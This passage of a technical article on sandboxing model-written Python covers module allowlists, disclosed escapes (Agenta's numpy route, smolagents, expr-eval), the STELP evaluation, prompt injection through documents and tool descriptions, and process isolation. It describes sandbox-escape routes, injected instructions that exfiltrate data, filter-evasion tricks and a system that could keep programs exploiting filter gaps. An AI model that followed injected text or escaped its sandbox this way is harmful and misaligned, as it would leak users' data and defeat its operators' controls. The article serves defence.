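| Rewriting (RestrictedPython) | The rewriter, the guards, CPython and all objects supplied | High for permitted syntax; works with existing libraries | Close to CPython, plus a call for each guarded operation | An attribute or library function that avoids the guard |
| Tree interpreter (`LocalPythonExecutor`) | The interpreter, CPython and permitted modules | Only the operations its authors have written; can use existing libraries | Probably slowest on long loops | Incomplete checks on the attributes of CPython objects |
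| Separate interpreter (Monty) | The new interpreter and the host functions | A subset of Python and its library; no third-party packages | Starts in about a millisecond from a running pool | A memory error in the interpreter, or a host function that allows too much |

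## Choosing the modules and functions the code may use

A filter can handle every construct in Python correctly and still fail because of one entry on its list of permitted imports. Suppose the online shop's staff want averages as well as sums, so the shop lets their scripts import pandas, a library for working with tables. The filter still blocks `open` and `import os`, but the scripts can now read and write files using pandas' own functions.

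### What comes with a module

A script that may import a module can use anything reachable through that module's attributes. In pandas, this includes the averaging functions that the shop had in mind, but also functions that read tables from any file or web address or save them to disk. It also includes a loader for Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code as it loads a file. Like most modules, pandas also holds references to other modules that its code imports.

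Such references can lead a long way. This script starts from one module and collects every other module it can reach through attributes:

```python
import statistics
from types import ModuleType

def reachable(module):
    found, waiting = {module.__name__}, [module]
    while waiting:
        for value in vars(waiting.pop()).values():
            if isinstance(value, ModuleType) and value.__name__ not in found:
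                found.add(value.__name__)
                waiting.append(value)
    return found

print("os" in reachable(statistics))
```

On Python 3.14 this prints `True`. The website in the blocklist example let its scripts use `statistics`, which imports `random`, which imports `os`. Hugging Face warns smolagents users about that last import. A rule against names that start with an underscore would block access to `os` through `random`, because `random` stores it as `_os`. But `statistics` also imports `sys` under its ordinary name, and `sys` holds the cache of every module the process has loaded, including `os`.

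A host can run this check on any module before permitting it. A result of `True` is a good reason to refuse the module, but `False` is only weak evidence that the module is safe, because the script doesn't look inside classes or functions and can't determine what a function does. Even `json`, which only converts between text and data, imports `codecs`, which has its own function for opening files.

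Five disclosed flaws began with something that the host had permitted:

| Flaw | Published | Severity | What the host permitted | What it led to | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-32807 | 30 July 2021 | Moderate | The `string` module, in Zope's AccessControl | Unsafe Python libraries | 4.3, 5.2 |
| CVE-2025-5120 | 27 July 2025 | 7.6 or 10.0 | Approved modules and functions, in smolagents 1.14.0 | The host system | 1.17.0 |
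| CVE-2025-12735 | 5 November 2025 | 9.8 | Functions among the variables, in expr-eval | The host system | 3.0.1 of a fork |
| CVE-2026-2654 | 18 February 2026 | 5.3 (v4) to 9.8 | The `requests` library, in smolagents | Internal network addresses | No fix listed |
| CVE-2026-27952 | 26 February 2026 | 8.8 or 9.9 | The numpy library, in Agenta | The API server | 0.48.1 |

Where the table gives more than one score, public databases disagree.

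### Numpy in Agenta

Agenta is an open-source platform for developing and testing applications built on language models. Its users can write Python code to evaluate results. Agenta ran this code inside its API server, under RestrictedPython, and let it import numpy, a library for arrays of numbers.

Part of numpy imports `inspect`, Python's standard module for introspection. According to MITRE's *Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026), a script could go through `inspect` to reach the cache of loaded modules, and then functions that run commands on the server. Anyone with an account could do this. RestrictedPython's default guard would have allowed every step, because none of the names involved starts with an underscore. Its syntax rules didn't block the route either, since it needs only ordinary attribute lookups.

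Agenta's developers fixed the flaw by removing numpy from the allowlist. From version 0.60, they dropped RestrictedPython and ran the code in a different way. MITRE gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026) gives it 9.9. The only difference between the scores is whether the damage counts as spreading beyond the vulnerable component, which is hard to decide when the sandbox and the server are the same process.

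NumPy's developers had never offered the protection that Agenta needed. The library's security page warns that NumPy isn't designed to be exposed directly to untrusted users, and that anyone who can freely call its functions has the same privileges as the process. SciPy, a related scientific library, has the same warning. NumPy's developers also don't treat a memory error as a security issue if exploiting it requires the ability to run Python code, so a host that permits NumPy can't count on a security advisory when somebody finds such an error.

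They are more confident about untrusted data, which they consider generally safe to load as long as pickle support is off. That suggests it is better for the host's own code to call numpy and for the script to supply only numbers.

Zope's developers had made a similar mistake by permitting all of Python's much smaller `string` module in their AccessControl package. GCVE's *GHSA-QCX9-J53G-CCGF* (2021) explains that a script could extend the module's `Formatter` class to reach unsafe libraries. By default, Zope lets only administrators write such scripts, so few sites were at risk. `Formatter` was also involved in RestrictedPython's formatting flaws of 2023 and 2026.

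### Inspecting every value in smolagents

The smolagents developers tried to let scripts import useful modules without reaching the dangerous modules inside them. In early 2025 their executor refused submodules whose names matched a list of dangerous patterns. They then added a stronger check that, according to Hugging Face, inspects every value an operation returns. The executor allowed ordinary numbers, strings and lists, but refused dangerous modules and functions such as `subprocess` and `os.system`.

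Checking the object is better than checking its name, because the executor can detect `os` even when `random` imports it as `_os`. The documentation for version 1.13.0 shows the executor blocking access to `os` this way. The check is still a blocklist, but of objects rather than names.

Version 1.14.0 had a sandbox escape, CVE-2025-5120. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) attributes it to approved modules and functions that an attacker could use to run any code, despite checks before and during execution. GitLab gives it a severity score of 10.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists 7.6, partly because that score is calculated for an attack that requires some action by a user.

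Inspecting returned values also can't show what a permitted function does internally. For example, pandas may save a table to a file and return only `None`, a harmless value.

### The NCC Group test

In July 2025, a researcher at the security company NCC Group tested how much the choice of modules matters in practice. By default, Hugging Face's smolagents library lets an agent's code import 11 modules: `collections`, `datetime`, `itertools`, `math`, `queue`, `random`, `re`, `stat`, `statistics`, `time` and `unicodedata`. Hugging Face's course on agents, which over 100,000 people had joined, included an example that also permitted `geopandas`, `json`, `numpy`, `pandas`, `plotly` and `shapely`. *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025) points out that the example came without a warning.

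Williams gave an agent the course's list of imports and no other tools. The test script could use either OpenAI's `gpt-4o-mini` or `qwen2.5-coder:7b`, a small model that runs locally. Williams asked the agent to read Python source files and create a new one, using only the data libraries. The agent could do both, though Williams describes the method as "not 100% reliable". An agent that can overwrite its own source files can plant code that runs outside the sandbox the next time the program starts.

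The test shows that the sandbox allowed the file access, but Williams doesn't report a success rate or separate results for the two models. The requests also went straight to the agent, so the test doesn't measure how often hostile text on a web page would have the same effect. The unreliability offers little protection, since an attacker can usually try again, and the models of late 2026 are much better at writing code than the two tested.

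A script can also do harm with a library's intended features. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, an image library. If a host allows Pillow so that an agent can edit pictures, the agent's code can save thousands of images and fill the disk.

### Requests: a flaw or a configuration mistake?

The `requests` library fetches web pages and sends data to them. If a host running smolagents permits it, scripts can contact any address the host's server can reach, including internal addresses closed to the public internet. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. Miggo, a security company, notes that one of these addresses on a cloud server may return temporary credentials for the cloud account.

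GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.24.0 as affected, with no fix, and adds that the vendor didn't respond to the report. Snyk, another vulnerability tracker, also lists no fixed version.

Miggo calls this a design weakness in the sandbox, because the executor doesn't check which addresses a script contacts. But it affects only hosts that have deliberately permitted `requests`, and the script uses the library for its intended purpose rather than escaping the sandbox. If Hugging Face added an address check to `requests.get`, a host that permitted another network library would still have the same problem, so the developers would need a check for every library that a host might permit.

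This looks mostly like a configuration mistake, though a list of imports makes it more likely. A developer who permits `requests` probably wants scripts to read only public web pages, but the list can't specify that restriction. The severity scores don't help settle the matter. GitLab lists 6.3, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) lists 9.8 under one version of the scoring system and 5.3 under a newer one.

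People who review bug reports have to make the same distinction. The huntr page *huggingface / smolagents*, which lists reports that might earn a reward, shows $250 for CVE-2025-5120. Another report, titled "Remote Code Execution via Insecure Authorized Imports in CodeAgent", was marked as spam. The title alone doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the argument or just thought the report was poor.

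Whoever adds a module to the allowlist is responsible for that choice. RestrictedPython's developers couldn't have prevented the Agenta flaw, because it was Agenta's developers who chose to permit numpy. Agenta's customers had no reason to suspect the flaw, so for them it was a flaw in the product. A developer who adds `requests` to smolagents is responsible in the same way as Agenta's developers.

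The developer can usually replace `requests` with a function that does one job, such as fetching exchange rates from a fixed address. If scripts must choose the address, the function should check the site's name against a list of permitted sites. It should also refuse redirects, because a permitted site could redirect the request to an internal address.

### Functions among the variables in expr-eval

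expr-eval is a JavaScript library for evaluating mathematical expressions, and over 250 other packages depend on it. It doesn't run JavaScript code directly. Yarn's *expr-eval-fork*, the documentation for a maintained copy, describes a small grammar of the library's own, in which the host can switch off operators it doesn't need. Cohen and Fogel cited the library as an allowlist that failed.

The fault lay in how the library handled functions supplied by the host, not in the grammar. To evaluate `2 * x + 1`, the host passes in an object that gives `x` a value. The library accepted functions in this object as well as numbers, and an expression could call any of them. The title of GitLab's *CVE-2025-12735* (2025) describes the fault as a failure to restrict the functions passed to `evaluate`. An attacker who could supply a crafted object could run any code on the host, and the 9.8 score assumes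 an attacker in that position. If the host filled the object only with its own numbers, an expression had no such function to call.

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) reports that the patch adds an allowlist of safe functions and requires the host to register any others. The fix is in a fork because the original project has released nothing since 2019. The fork's changelog lists the fix under version 3.0.0, but NVD's *CVE-2025-12735* lists that version as vulnerable, and the CERT Coordination Center says 3.0.1 resolves the problem.

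The price checker already keeps such a list in `CALL`, so a formula couldn't call `prices` even if someone put a function there by mistake.

### Two functions instead of pandas

The shop can give its staff averages without letting their scripts import pandas. It should begin by collecting examples of what they want to calculate, as it did for the node types. Suppose they need only to read a column of numbers and take a mean. The shop's own code can keep the table and offer two functions:

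```python
import math
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.DataFrame({
    "price": [5, 20, 30],
    "quantity": [2, 1, 4],
    "email": ["ana@example.com", "ben@example.com", "cy@example.com"],
})
COLUMNS = {"price", "quantity"}

def column(name):
    if type(name) is not str or name not in COLUMNS:
        raise ValueError("refused column")
    return [float(value) for value in orders[name]]

def mean(values):
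    if type(values) is not list or not 1 <= len(values) <= 100_000:
        raise ValueError("refused: expected 1 to 100,000 numbers")
    if any(type(value) not in (int, float) for value in values):
        raise ValueError("refused: expected plain numbers")
    return math.fsum(values) / len(values)

print(mean([x for x in column("price") if x > 10]))
```

This prints `25.0`, the mean of 20 and 30. Staff would write the expression inside `print`. To allow it, the shop must put `ListComp` on the price checker's list of node types, both function names in `READ` and `CALL`, and the functions themselves in the `names` dictionary. In smolagents, a host can do much the same with the `additional_functions` setting, which Hugging Face documents alongside the setting for extra imports.

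Both functions check their arguments before using them. `column` accepts only two names, so a script can't read customers' email addresses, and `column` never passes an arbitrary string to pandas. NumPy's developers similarly warn against using a user's text to set an array's data type. The functions compare exact types because a script that can define classes could otherwise pass in its own kind of string or list, whose methods would run inside the shop's function.

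The values that the functions return need as much care as their arguments. If `column` ended with `return orders[name]`, the script would receive a pandas object, and could use its methods to save a file without importing pandas. Returning a mean can cause the same problem, because `orders["price"].mean()` usually gives a numpy number, which looks like an ordinary `float` but has a `tofile` method that writes to disk. For each returned object, the host should list the attributes a script could use and then check what those return, which is quick for a list of plain numbers.

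The functions are objects too, and `column`, like the website's `average`, has a `__globals__` attribute, which here gives access to the whole table and to pandas. The price checker blocks attribute lookups. A sandbox that allows them needs either to block access to `__globals__` or to keep the functions in another process, as Monty does, and pass only arguments and results between the processes.

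Data passed between processes should be in a format that can't contain code. The smolagents executors that run code remotely use JSON by default and raise an error for any object they can't safely convert. The host can turn on pickle, but then loading a result from the sandbox could run code in the host.

The host has to review its list whenever it upgrades Python or a library. A library's developers may add an import in any release, and they have no reason to announce it, because it isn't part of the documented interface. Running `reachable` before and after the upgrade will reveal some of these changes. AccessControl's flaw shows that upgrading Python can also make an existing entry unsafe, since permitting `string` was exploitable on Python 3 but not on Python 2.7. The shop has less to review, because its scripts can't call new pandas functions, but it should check that `column` still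 returns plain numbers.

### What the code's author loses

Users can't group orders by city, join two tables, parse dates or draw a chart, as they could with pandas. They can write a few things themselves, such as a total for large orders, but someone at the shop has to approve anything that needs another column. Scripts will also be slower on large tables, because `column` copies the data into a Python list each time a script calls it. If a language model writes the scripts, its instructions have to describe the two functions, and it may still try to import pandas.

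The shop can recover some of this by adding functions for common requests, such as one that returns the mean price for each city. Each addition needs the same checks on its arguments and results. For formulas and routine reports, a dozen functions may be enough. An analyst exploring unfamiliar data can't predict which functions they'll need, and a host that tries to wrap everything will end up maintaining a poor copy of pandas. In that case the host would do better to permit pandas itself, in a separate process that holds only the data the analyst may see and has no passwords or network access.

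## When a language model writes the code

The online shop could replace pandas with two functions because it knew roughly what its staff would write. Suppose it now lets them ask questions in plain English, and a language model writes a short script to answer each one. Every question then produces new code that runs within seconds, usually without anyone reading it first.

A language model that writes code may also read text from outside the shop, such as a supplier's price list that staff attach or a web page they ask about. Through prompt injection, instructions in that text can end up as code. When the sandbox rejects a formula, the person who wrote it may give up or ask a colleague, but software that calls a model usually reports the failure to the model and asks for another version, so the model can submit ten different scripts in a minute.

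A model makes the filter easier to build in one way, because the shop can have it answer a few hundred typical questions and collect the node types and function names from the scripts, instead of waiting for staff to write some. But the shop has to repeat this whenever it changes models. Saveliev and colleagues compared five models in SeqMaestro, their tool for studying DNA and RNA sequences. About 20 per cent of the batches of functions from GPT-4o failed to parse because of irregular formatting. With DeepSeek V3.2, 13 per cent of functions still failed after automatic repair, while GPT-5.4 had hardly any failures. These failures were mostly broken programs rather than filter rejections, but a filter's rejection rate could easily vary as much from model to model.

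### From a document to a program

Suppose a staff member attaches a supplier's new price list and asks how it compares with the shop's average price. A line near the end of the list states that every price report must include customers' email addresses. The model may treat this as part of the task and write:

```python
[mean(column("price")), column("email")]
```

If the shop allows `List` nodes, the price checker accepts this script, because `mean` and `column` are permitted functions and `"email"` is an ordinary string constant. The script fails only when `column` runs and checks its argument against the two column names it allows. The syntax check limits which functions a script can call, but each function has to check its own arguments.

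In Microsoft's demonstration with a hotel-finding agent, the model supplied only a city name, which the Semantic Kernel framework put between quotation marks in a line of Python. A value containing a quotation mark could end the string early, so that Python treated the rest as code.

The framework's blocklist and its removal of the built-ins failed to stop that code. The line also passed the filter's check for a `lambda` expression because it was still one. The researchers sent the hostile text as a prompt, but a document that an agent reads could also contain it.

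The framework could have compared each hotel's city directly with the supplied text, without generating code. A stray quotation mark would then have been an ordinary character in the name of a nonexistent city.

Injection can do more damage when the agent is a programmer's assistant with access to a whole machine. *SkillShield* (2026), a paper on protecting such agents, lists deleting files, gaining extra privileges and installing a backdoor among the possible results. It also cites InjecAgent, a benchmark of more than 1,000 test cases on which GPT-4 was substantially vulnerable to injected instructions. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is better evidence that injection can work than of how often it works now.

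Some developers try to remove hostile instructions before the model reads them, for example with a blocklist of phrases such as "ignore previous". According to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), simple disguises such as encoding the text or splitting words get past most such filters. Whoever writes the code filter should therefore assume that some hostile instructions will reach the model.

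### How STELP runs a program

Researchers at the bank Capital One built STELP for code that has to run before a human could review it. As the January 2026 paper *STELP* describes, the host first chooses a subset of Python's grammar, along with the tools, built-ins and modules that programs may use. STELP parses each program into a syntax tree and checks its node types against the chosen grammar. It then walks through the tree, using a separate function for each node type.

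To run `x = 1 + 3`, for example, the function for assignments calls the function for arithmetic, which adds the two constants, and STELP stores the result under `x`. The Python version is therefore a tree interpreter, although the T in STELP stands for "transpilation", which means translating source code from one form to another. The function for `Call` nodes looks up each called function in the host's lists. It sends calls to outside tools through a separate proxy service, with a time limit and automatic retries.

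Checking calls one at a time means that a program can be stopped after some of its lines have already run. In one of the researchers' examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds a record to a database, and then tries to open a network connection on its last line. STELP blocks only the last line, so if the model rewrites the program, the new version may add the same record again. The price checker avoids this by checking every call in the tree before it runs anything. STELP could do the same for calls that use a plain name, and keep the later check for functions that it can identify only during execution.

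### The test on 634 programs

The researchers took 164 safe programs from HumanEval, a public set of programming exercises, and asked the model Llama 3.3 70B to insert one of 12 kinds of weakness into them, such as an endless loop, a file left open or a call that runs text as code. People then removed incorrect results, which left 470 unsafe programs. The researchers ran all 634 programs through STELP and through CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it.

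| | STELP | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs blocked | 470 of 470 (100%) | About 320 of 470 (68%) |
| Unsafe programs allowed | 0 | About 150 |
| Safe programs allowed | 161 of 164 (98.1%) | 152 or 153 of 164 (93%) |
| Safe programs refused | 3 | 11 or 12 |

The counts follow from the published percentages. The researchers also recorded what stopped each unsafe program in STELP:

| What stopped the program | Unsafe programs |
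|---|---|
| A function that wasn't on the list | 311 |
| A loop beginning `while True` | 70 |
| A limit on time, call depth or nested loops | 32 |
| An error such as a missing key or a wrong type | 30 |
| A module that wasn't on the list | 22 |
| A node type that wasn't on the list | 5 |

The grammar allowlist stopped only five programs, about 1 per cent, while the list of functions stopped two-thirds. This was partly because the test allowed most common constructs. An allowlist of node types is most useful against unusual syntax, which ordinary careless programs rarely contain.

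Standard Python would probably have stopped many of the 30 programs that ended in an error. One of the 12 weaknesses, writing past the end of a list, can corrupt memory in C but only raises an error in Python.

The researchers chose STELP's permissions by hand as the smallest set that would let the 164 safe programs run, then measured how many of those same programs ran. The figure of 98.1 per cent therefore doesn't show how many safe programs STELP would refuse in practice. The researchers could have chosen the permissions using half of the programs and tested them on the other half.

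The comparison also favours STELP, because CodeShield's rules were not fitted to these programs. The researchers say CodeShield covers only two of the 12 weaknesses, and those two account for 80 of the unsafe programs. It still blocked about 320, which suggests that many of the others also contained a familiar dangerous call.

The perfect score on unsafe programs is more seriously limited because Llama wasn't given STELP's permissions, asked to get past them, or allowed another try after a refusal. Its instructions asked only for particular weaknesses, with comments explaining them. The result is good evidence that STELP stops typical careless code, but weak evidence that it stops code written to defeat it. The test permitted the modules `random` and `string`, for example. `random` holds a reference to `os`, and scripts have used a class in `string` to get around RestrictedPython's guards.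 A test against attackers would need programs that try such routes.

Running the tree node by node added little time to most programs. Across 262 programs, each run 30 times, STELP's median overhead compared with Python's own `exec` was 0.19 milliseconds. The mean was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs were much slower, and the worst took an extra 520 milliseconds. The 200-millisecond time limit from the safety test would presumably have stopped that program. In a separate test, all 361 programs produced the correct output, but the researchers had first selected programs that fitted their permissions.

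When STELP rejects a program, a second model turns the error into advice, and the model that wrote the program tries again. Llama models doing both jobs repaired 90.2 per cent of programs in fewer than two retries, but 8 per cent needed more than ten. If these are percentages of the 470 unsafe programs, they amount to about 424 and 38 programs. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and Llama was probably trained on its solutions, so new code is likely to be harder to repair.

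### Filters in four research systems

Other research systems of 2026 use simpler filters, and their developers claim less for them. DrugClaw's filter checks short scripts that query drug databases. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* reports that the filter refused fewer than 1 per cent of programs and that fewer than 0.5 per cent of database calls timed out. These low figures are plausible because each program has one narrow job and rarely needs anything the filter forbids.

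Saveliev and colleagues warn that because SeqMaestro's prompts contain rows of the user's data, someone could prepare a data file that steers the model into writing harmful code. SeqMaestro checks the code's syntax tree, compiles that same tree, and runs the result with few built-ins. Its developers say these measures make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that protecting against a determined adversary requires an isolated process. SeqMaestro also stores each function's results so that later comparisons don't rerun the code.

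*SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn in which one model improves another's instructions. The first model writes Python to analyse the second's mistakes and may import eight modules, including pandas and numpy. Lu and colleagues call filters of this kind "known-leaky" and say theirs isn't built for adversaries. They assume a trusted model and trusted internal data, and recommend a container or WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation, if users supply the data. They saw no escape attempts in more than 200 runs, but they don't count this as a security evaluation. The data in those runs was trusted, so it wasn't designed to make the model attempt an escape.

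SPEAR also shows why developers accept a leaky filter instead of offering a few safe functions. Lu and colleagues replaced the Python tool with two ready-made functions, one that counted which categories the other model confused and one that calculated scores for groups of examples. On a task about job locations, agreement with human judges fell from 0.44 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model needed to write analyses that nobody had planned for, just as an analyst can't say in advance which parts of pandas they will use.

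MoMHa, in which an agent writes the programs that surround a language model, adjusts its filter to the task. According to Mukherjee and Tanjim, tasks such as writing database queries have strict rules on imports and output. MoMHa's exception for mathematical expressions allows both `eval` and `compile`, which lets every mathematics program run any text as Python, although most probably need only arithmetic. A function built on a small tree interpreter could evaluate the expressions instead.

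Besides filtering the programs, MoMHa runs them with time limits and almost no environment variables. But Claude Code, the agent that writes the programs, also reads about 82 files per round with ordinary command-line tools, and the filter doesn't apply to those commands.

| System | Main rules | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | Permitted grammar, tools, built-ins and modules | A model gives advice and the program's author tries again |
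| DrugClaw | Nine banned node types; permitted modules and built-ins | The system runs a standard query instead |
| SeqMaestro | Permitted modules; banned names and attributes | The system discards the function and counts it |
| SPEAR | Permitted modules; banned calls | The model receives the error and chooses its next step |
| MoMHa | Banned imports, calls and attributes, varying by task | The system logs the refusal and asks for another program |

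### Error messages and retries

A detailed error message helps an honest model fix its code. If its script imports pandas, the model can usually write a working version once it is told that imports aren't available but `column` and `mean` are. If the message is only "refused", the model may remove the wrong line. But the detailed message also helps a model that is following an attacker's instructions.

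How much a refusal message reveals depends on the kind of filter. With a short allowlist, it reveals almost nothing new, because the model's instructions should already describe what scripts may use. With a blocklist, the model can work out which names are listed and which are missing by seeing what gets refused. Vague messages only slow this down, since the model can still learn the same thing from which scripts run. If the filter is open source, an attacker can read the rules directly. A host that relies on vague messages for security probably needs a better filter.

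Limiting retries is more useful. If each new version had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through a gap, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one of ten versions would get through. In STELP's test, most repairs succeeded in fewer than two retries, so a host could stop after two and reject few harmless programs.

Error messages can also carry an attack. STELP gives its advice-writing model the console output and the last values of the program's variables. If one of those variables holds text from a supplier's file, the model receives any instructions in that text and could repeat them in its advice. It would also receive any private data in the variables. A safer message uses fixed wording and adds only the line number and the kind of construct, such as `line 2: no attribute lookups; use column(name) or mean(values)`.

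If the filter refuses a program, DrugClaw doesn't retry but sends the original question to the database through a standard function. A steered model therefore gets no second attempt, and the user still gets an answer. However, the system records the failure only in a log, so an attack could go unnoticed unless somebody reads the log.

SeqMaestro discards any function that the filter refuses, but if a permitted function fails on the data, it returns the function to the model once with a description of the problem. Discarding refused functions works well because SeqMaestro asks for many functions and doesn't need all of them. The shop needs one script that answers the question, so it would have to allow at least one retry after a refusal.

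It should also count refusals, as SeqMaestro does. A model that isn't trying to escape the sandbox tends to repeat a few mistakes, such as importing pandas, so several attempts in a row to reach different introspection attributes would be a good reason to end the session and inspect the model's input.

### Models that search for gaps

Attackers can use models to study a filter before they approach the host. Cohen and Fogel had a language model write test expressions for each type of syntax that n8n's JavaScript filter didn't handle. They found the flaw involving spread syntax by running these expressions against the filter and having the model refine them. They estimate that testing every unhandled type this way takes hours rather than months.

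Filters are well suited to this kind of search because a program can check whether each expression reached a forbidden object. An incomplete blocklist used to have some protection because finding a gap took a specialist's time and patience. Models have removed much of that protection, and they continue to get better and cheaper. A filter's developers can run the same search before release, although finding no gap doesn't prove that none exists.

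A model may also get past a restriction without an outsider asking it to. A system like MoMHa, which tries about 100 programs per task and keeps those with better scores, could in principle keep a program that scores better by using a gap in its filter. Trusted inputs may therefore not be enough to make model-written code trustworthy, which would weaken the assumption behind SPEAR's sandbox.

### Permitted tools used for the wrong purpose

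Suppose the shop's staff want to email their results, so the shop adds a function called `send_report`. A model then writes this script:

```python
send_report("sales@supplier.example", column("quantity"))
```

Suppose a language model writes a script that sends the quantities in a shop's orders to a supplier. The script is correct if a staff member asked for this, but it leaks confidential data if the request came from a line in the supplier's own file. The code is the same in both cases, so no filter that examines only the code can tell them apart.

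An attacker can hide such a request in the description of a tool. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool for fetching user data, an example that *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* reproduces. The description included instructions for agents to first read a file of cloud credentials and put its contents in one of the tool's parameters, so the credentials were sent out in an ordinary call to an approved tool.

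Microsoft found a similar problem in Semantic Kernel, separate from the flaw in its search feature. The framework could run model-written Python in a cloud sandbox that had its own files and was isolated from the host. It also had a function for copying files from the sandbox to the host. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally made this function available to the model, which could specify where on the host to save the file.

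A steered model could therefore write a program inside the sandbox and copy it to a folder whose programs Windows runs when a user signs in. The cloud sandbox worked as intended, and checking the Python code wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the copying happened in a separate tool call. Version 1.71.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-25592, by removing the model's access to the copying function and restricting where that function can save files. A matching upload function could read any file on the host, including access keys. Microsoft restricted that function too, but developers have to turn the protection on.

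A narrower tool is often the simplest defence. If `send_report` took no address and always emailed the staff member who asked the question, a supplier's file couldn't redirect the report. The shop could no longer send reports to anyone else automatically, but staff could forward them after reading them.

### Tracking where data came from

For tools that can't be that narrow, the host needs to know where the values in a call came from. Automation platforms tend to lose this information. Cohen and Fogel describe a support form whose contents pass through a step that adds details and another that formats a reply, before a final step sends the reply using the company's credentials. Each step treats its input as the platform's own data, although a stranger typed it. Cohen and Fogel call this "trust laundering".

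A tree interpreter can keep the information, because it handles every value in the program. It attaches a set of sources to each value and combines the sets whenever it combines the values:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Labelled:
    value: object
    sources: frozenset

def add(left, right):
    return Labelled(left.value + right.value, left.sources | right.sources)

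def send_report(address, text):
    if address.sources != {"user"}:
        raise ValueError("refused: the user did not supply this address")
    print("sending to", address.value)

heading = Labelled("Units sold: ", frozenset({"user"}))
units = Labelled("7", frozenset({"orders"}))
print(sorted(add(heading, units).sources))
```

This prints `['orders', 'user']`, because the combined text contains data from both. `send_report` rejects an address that came from a supplier's file, even if the script built it from several pieces. `send_report` could check the sources of the text in the same way.

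The interpreter also has to track conditions. A script can test whether sales are above 100 and send the constant "yes" or "no", which reveals something about the orders without copying any of them. The interpreter must therefore add the condition's source labels to the result. In a long script, most values may then have most of the labels, and the host will refuse legitimate requests.

Constants are harder to track. If the model has read the supplier's file, it can write the supplier's address directly into the script, and the interpreter can't determine whether the address came from the user or the file, so the host should treat every constant as if it could have come from anything the model has read. Tracking works better if the model writes the script from the user's request alone and the script then reads the file as data.

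*Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead asks a model to judge the purpose of a call. The host wraps each piece of retrieved text in tags that name the tool it came from. Before a high-risk call, a reviewing model compares the call with the user's original request and decides whether hidden instructions have hijacked it. The reviewer also considers text that the agent read but didn't cite, since an agent may follow an instruction in a file and then attribute the result to the user. This can distinguish the two reasons for emailing the supplier, which a code filter can't do. But the reviewer is also a language model, so text written by an attacker may mislead it too.

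Attackers can also forge labels inside the text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to read the comments on a bug report and apply only the maintainer's fix. The agent receives the comments and the commenters' names as one piece of text. An attacker posts a comment that imitates this format, so part of it looks like a separate comment from the maintainer. All three agents tested ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine, whichever of GitHub's two tools fetched the comments.

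The agents were still doing what the developer had asked, so a reviewer that compared the command with the request might well have approved it. A more reliable defence is to store each comment author's name in a separate field, as the `Labelled` class does with sources. Ordinary code can then check that field and discard comments from untrusted authors before the model reads them.

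## Isolating the process and testing the whole

If a script gets through an unnoticed gap in the online shop's filter, the damage it can do depends on the process it runs in. It could use the customer database and the payment keys if it runs in the shop's web server, but it could do very little in a separate process with no secrets, no network connection and only a few seconds to run.

### From a second process to a second machine

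The cheapest outer layer is a second Python process with limits on it. On Linux, the shop could start one like this:

```python
import resource, subprocess, sys

def limit():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (2, 2))
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (2**29, 2**29))

script = "print(sum([24.0, 36.0]))"
result = subprocess.run(
    [sys.executable, "-I", "-c", script],
    env={}, preexec_fn=limit, timeout=5,
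    capture_output=True, text=True,
)
print(result.stdout.strip())
```

This prints `60.0`. The second process gets two seconds of processor time, 512 megabytes of memory and no environment variables, and the server stops waiting after five seconds. The formula that builds a 100-gigabyte string now fails with a `MemoryError`, and the operating system kills the loop of 10³⁶ steps. The server keeps running in both cases. It still needs a limit on output, because `subprocess.run` holds everything the script prints in the server's memory.

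The second process runs under the server's user account, so a script that gets past the filter can still read any file the server can read and make network connections.

A system-call filter removes some of that access. On Linux, a process can use seccomp to give up system calls it doesn't need and Landlock to give up access to files and network ports. Wang and Zheng's tool, Sandlock, combines the two and needs no administrator rights. But the permitted calls still go to the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a bug in how the kernel handles one of them could give a script control of the machine. Filters also need tailoring to each program. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox from Google, warn that a safe filter may be impossible for a program that depends on a very broad call such as `ioctl`.

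A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, so the program can't reach the host's files unless the host shares them. But containers on the same machine share its kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running AI agents in small virtual machines, notes that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written in the language Go, between the container and the host. If a script asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. For other calls gVisor may need the host, but it then makes a call of its own from a short permitted list. To reach the host, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the Linux kernel, which share no code. gVisor doesn't stop attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of the processor, and gVisor's *Security Model*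 leaves limits on memory and processor time to the host. Programs can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't rewritten.

A virtual machine runs its own complete Linux kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. An ordinary virtual machine is slow to start, so hosts that run short scripts use microVMs, which leave out most of the virtual devices. Firecracker, AWS's microVM software, gives each machine one processor and 128 MiB of memory by default. A script can still attack the software that runs the virtual machine, or misuse a network connection the host provides. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but warn that virtualization alone doesn't necessarily make a system more secure, because much depends on the device code the host exposes.

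WebAssembly is an instruction format for running programs inside a browser or another host program. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the host supplies, so it has no access to files or the network by default, though the supplied functions can give it that access. n8n's earlier Python node used Pyodide, a WebAssembly build of CPython, but this didn't prevent an escape from the node's sandbox.

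### PyPy's sandbox

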